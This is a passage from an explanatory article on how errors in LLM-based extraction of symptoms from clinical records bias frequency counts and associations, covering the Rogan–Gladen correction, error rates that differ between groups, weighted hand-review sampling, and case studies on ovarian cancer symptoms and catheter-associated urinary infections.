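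The errors didn't cancel out evenly over time, however. At six months, the LLMs found diarrhea in 45.5% of patients and the experts found it in 63.6%. At 24 months, the LLMs found it in 30.8% and the experts in 15.4%. The LLMs' figures show a drop of about a third, while the experts' show a drop of about three-quarters. The 24-month figures cover only 13 patients, so the gap there is two people. In 12 of the 29 errors, the supporting note was in a neighboring time window, which matters much more for a trend than for a total.

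### Correcting a count

An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backward from the reported frequency. The flagged patients are the correctly flagged ones plus the false alarms:

reported = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true frequency gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

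For the invented system, this gives (0.0625 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, which is the true value.

When a symptom is rare, its estimated frequency depends heavily on the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 0.99, one point too high, would give an estimate of 6.1%. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.80, seven points too low, would move the estimate only to 5.4%. Assuming a specificity of 0.93 would give a negative frequency, which is a warning that the validation figures don't fit the data.

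The correction also adds uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no HIV. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, which other researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV. If the evaluator of the invented system checked 100 patients with the symptom and 400 without it, the interval around the corrected 5% would be about 1.7 points either way.

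The sensitivity and specificity also have to be accurate for the patients being counted, and error rates measured at one hospital often don't carry over to another. An older Dutch study, *Contextual property detection in Dutch diagnosis descriptions for uncertainty, laterality and temporality*, applied the estimator to the output of a rule-based program to estimate how often edited diagnoses in an Amsterdam data set expressed uncertainty, side of the body or timing.

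### Errors that differ between groups

When a study compares groups, it matters whether the system makes errors at the same rates in each. If it does, the association usually looks weaker than it is. For example, if a symptom affects 10% of one group and 5% of another, the hypothetical system reports 10.5% and 6.25%, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.7.

Error rates that differ between groups can create a false association. Suppose a symptom has a true frequency of 5% at two clinics. One clinic uses a template with long lists of denied symptoms, which lowers the system's specificity there to 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the other. If sensitivity is 0.87 at both, the measured frequencies are 8.2% and 5.3%, and the first clinic seems to have an outbreak.

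Extraction errors can also hide a real difference between groups. If a symptom's true frequency is 8% in one group, but the system finds only 60% of those cases because doctors record the symptom in a type of note it never receives, it reports 6.6% once false positives are included. That is close to the 6.25% it reports for a group with a true frequency of 5%.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula separately to each group fixes all of these examples if the evaluator has measured sensitivity and specificity in each group, but an overall F1 is not enough. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, points out that two systems with identical recall, precision and F1 can bias the same study by different amounts, because their errors may be related to other variables in different ways. This is a particular problem for researchers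 who buy extracted data and never see the notes. Sondhi proposes that sellers also report how well the extracted variables, taken together, predict the true ones.

In *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026) studied whether, among 1,026 cancer patients on drugs that stimulate the immune system, those who already had an autoimmune disease were at higher risk of immune side effects. With labels from diagnosis codes, their risk appeared to be 53% higher (hazard ratio 1.53, interval 1.12 to 2.09). With labels from a full chart review, there was no clear difference (0.93, interval 0.67 to 1.29). The diagnosis codes didn't come from an LLM, and they were right about side effects for only 58.8% of patients. But a more accurate system could also mislead a study this way if its errors differed between the groups.

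### Checking a random sample by hand

The safest remedy is to have people read a sample of the records, chosen with known probabilities. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose reviewing every flagged patient and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

For the invented system at 5% prevalence, that means reading the records of all 625 flagged patients and finding that 435 have the symptom. Suppose the reviewers also read 500 of the 9,375 unflagged records and find 3 misses. Each sampled record stands for 18.75 patients, so they estimate 56 misses. That brings their estimate to 491 patients with the symptom, give or take about 60, compared with the true number of 500.

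Without the weighting, the reviewers would count 438 patients with the symptom, 435 of whom the system had flagged, and would report a sensitivity of 99% instead of 87%.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, extends the idea to studies that relate a label to an outcome. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the records into groups by how likely the LLM is to flag them, given their other characteristics.
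2. Draw a sample from every group, including both flagged and unflagged records.
3. Have two readers label the sample by a written rule, without seeing the outcome.
4. In each group, take the averages based on the LLM's labels for all records and add the average gap between the readers' labels and the LLM's in the sample. Then calculate the association from the corrected averages.

In Farahat's example, a small LLM labeled 35,618 job postings as remote or on-site. Its false alarm rate was below 1%, so the common practice of checking only the flagged records would have made it look excellent. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the remote jobs it caught, because the LLM tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting. As a result, remote jobs seemed to pay about 9% more than on-site ones, when the corrected figure was about 15%. Labeling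 ten times as many postings would have narrowed the interval around the wrong estimate without reducing the error.

The same could happen if a system overlooks a symptom in long clinical notes, since sicker patients tend to have longer ones. Hiding the outcome from whoever reads the notes also seems wise, because a reader who knows that a patient later developed cancer may look harder for bloating.

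Researchers could discard the LLM's labels and analyze only the hand-checked sample, which avoids the bias but wastes most of the data. The newer methods also use the LLM's labels, which narrow the interval more when they are of better quality. When Xie and colleagues treated only about 15% of their charts as reviewed, adding the poor code-based labels narrowed the interval for autoimmune disease by just 6%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a related method, design-based supervised learning, that gives valid results no matter how biased the LLM is. It requires only that every record had a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

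### Symptoms before ovarian cancer

*Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer* compared 136 women who had the disease with 1,360 women of similar age who had visited the same types of clinic. GPT-4o searched about 46,000 reports from the previous year for 17 symptoms and signs. Its pooled F1 was 0.83 on 100 test reports annotated by two medical students. Using codes and text together, 14 of the 17 features were significantly more common in women with cancer, compared with 8 using codes alone. Fatigue, loss of appetite and weight loss were among the features that were significant only in the combined data.

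All 100 test reports came from women with cancer, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o made the same errors on the other women's reports. The researchers also used those 100 reports to choose the better of two prompts for each symptom, which left none for an independent test.

The biggest concern is that women with cancer had more visits than women without it (a median of 13 versus 7) and more reports. The paper gives averages of 50.7 and 33.8 reports per woman, but dividing its totals by the number of women gives 33.6 and 30.4. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly found a symptom in 1% of reports and one such report was enough to flag a woman. Even if the symptom were unrelated to cancer, its odds would appear 1.1 times as high in women with cancer using the smaller averages, and 1.6 times as high using the larger ones.

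An error of that size could not explain the result for bloating, where the published counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. It could explain a good part of the result for nausea, where the ratio is about 1.9. GPT-4o did make errors of this kind, sometimes reading "poorer appetite" as nausea and advice beginning "If you develop abdominal pain" as a symptom.

Even with perfect extraction, a woman who sees doctors more often has more chances to have a real symptom written down. *Detection Bias in EHR-Based Research on Clinical Exposures and Dementia* describes this effect, and the imbalance behind it is common. In *Identifying Symptoms Prior to Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Diagnosis in Real-World Care Settings*, patients with cancer had about 156 notes each, and the comparison group had about 70 each. Researchers can adjust for the number of visits, but this can overcorrect. *Leveraging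 health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss* adjusted for visits only as a secondary check, because frequent visits can be a result of the conditions under study. The ovarian cancer study looked at each feature separately and made no such adjustment.

This design tolerates boundary errors and wrong body systems because only the presence or absence of each of 17 named features matters. It also tolerates scattered misses, because another report may mention the same symptom. It is much less tolerant of false alarms, including denied or hypothetical symptoms recorded as present.

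### Counting catheter infections

US hospitals report urinary infections caused by catheters under a standard definition that requires both a symptom and a positive urine culture. At one St. Louis hospital, a program flags possible cases and trained staff read each chart. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Nordman, Najjuuko and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could do part of the reading.

They gave GPT-4o only the part that needs free text. Rules checked the culture, the catheter dates and the recorded temperature, and GPT-4o looked in the notes for symptoms such as tenderness above the pubic bone. It read only passages of about 300 words around relevant terms. On 919 flagged cases, 291 of which staff had confirmed, the methods compared as follows:

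| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fever alone | 77.7% | 97.1% |
| Rules plus GPT-4o reading whole notes | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Rules plus GPT-4o reading selected passages | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o applying the whole definition | 88.7% | 86.3% |

The best method missed 29 infections and raised 41 false alarms, so it counted 303 infections where the staff had counted 291. Experts reread the 70 disagreements and found that 32 of the false alarms were real infections and 8 of the 29 missed cases were not infections. With those corrections, sensitivity was 93.3% and specificity 98.5% (the abstract gives 93.6% and 98.6%). These figures still leave out errors that both the system and the staff made.

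Only 7 of the 41 false alarms came from GPT-4o misreading a symptom, for example by attributing back pain from a broken vertebra to a catheter. More than half of the misses involved symptoms that staff had identified but that were not in the notes the system received.

A missed symptom doesn't change the result when the patient also had a fever, because one qualifying symptom is enough. Staff could catch false alarms if they keep reviewing the positive cases, and they would read about two-thirds fewer charts. But nobody would look at a case the system had missed, and Nordman and colleagues say that 90% sensitivity is too low for surveillance. Staff could estimate the number of misses by reading a random sample of the negative cases.

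### Symptoms as predictors

The Dutch study of lower respiratory infections extracted symptoms as inputs to a prediction model. The better classifier's F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 across symptoms, so an average would be a poor guide for anyone using just one symptom.

Some of the low scores reflect a shortage of examples. In *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, each F1 is the average of three scores, for "present", "absent" and "not reported". Doctors recorded chills as absent in about 6 of the 2,000 patients, or roughly one in each test set of 400. A third of the score for chills could therefore depend on a single patient.

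A symptom that the system extracts poorly will look less important in a prediction model than it is. Confusion, for example, was one of the hardest symptoms to extract, and it might matter a great deal for predicting death. The forecasts can still be reasonable, because the prediction model learns how much weight to give each extracted symptom. It can tolerate almost any kind of error that stays consistent, but a hospital that replaces the extraction model changes the errors and would need to test the prediction model again.
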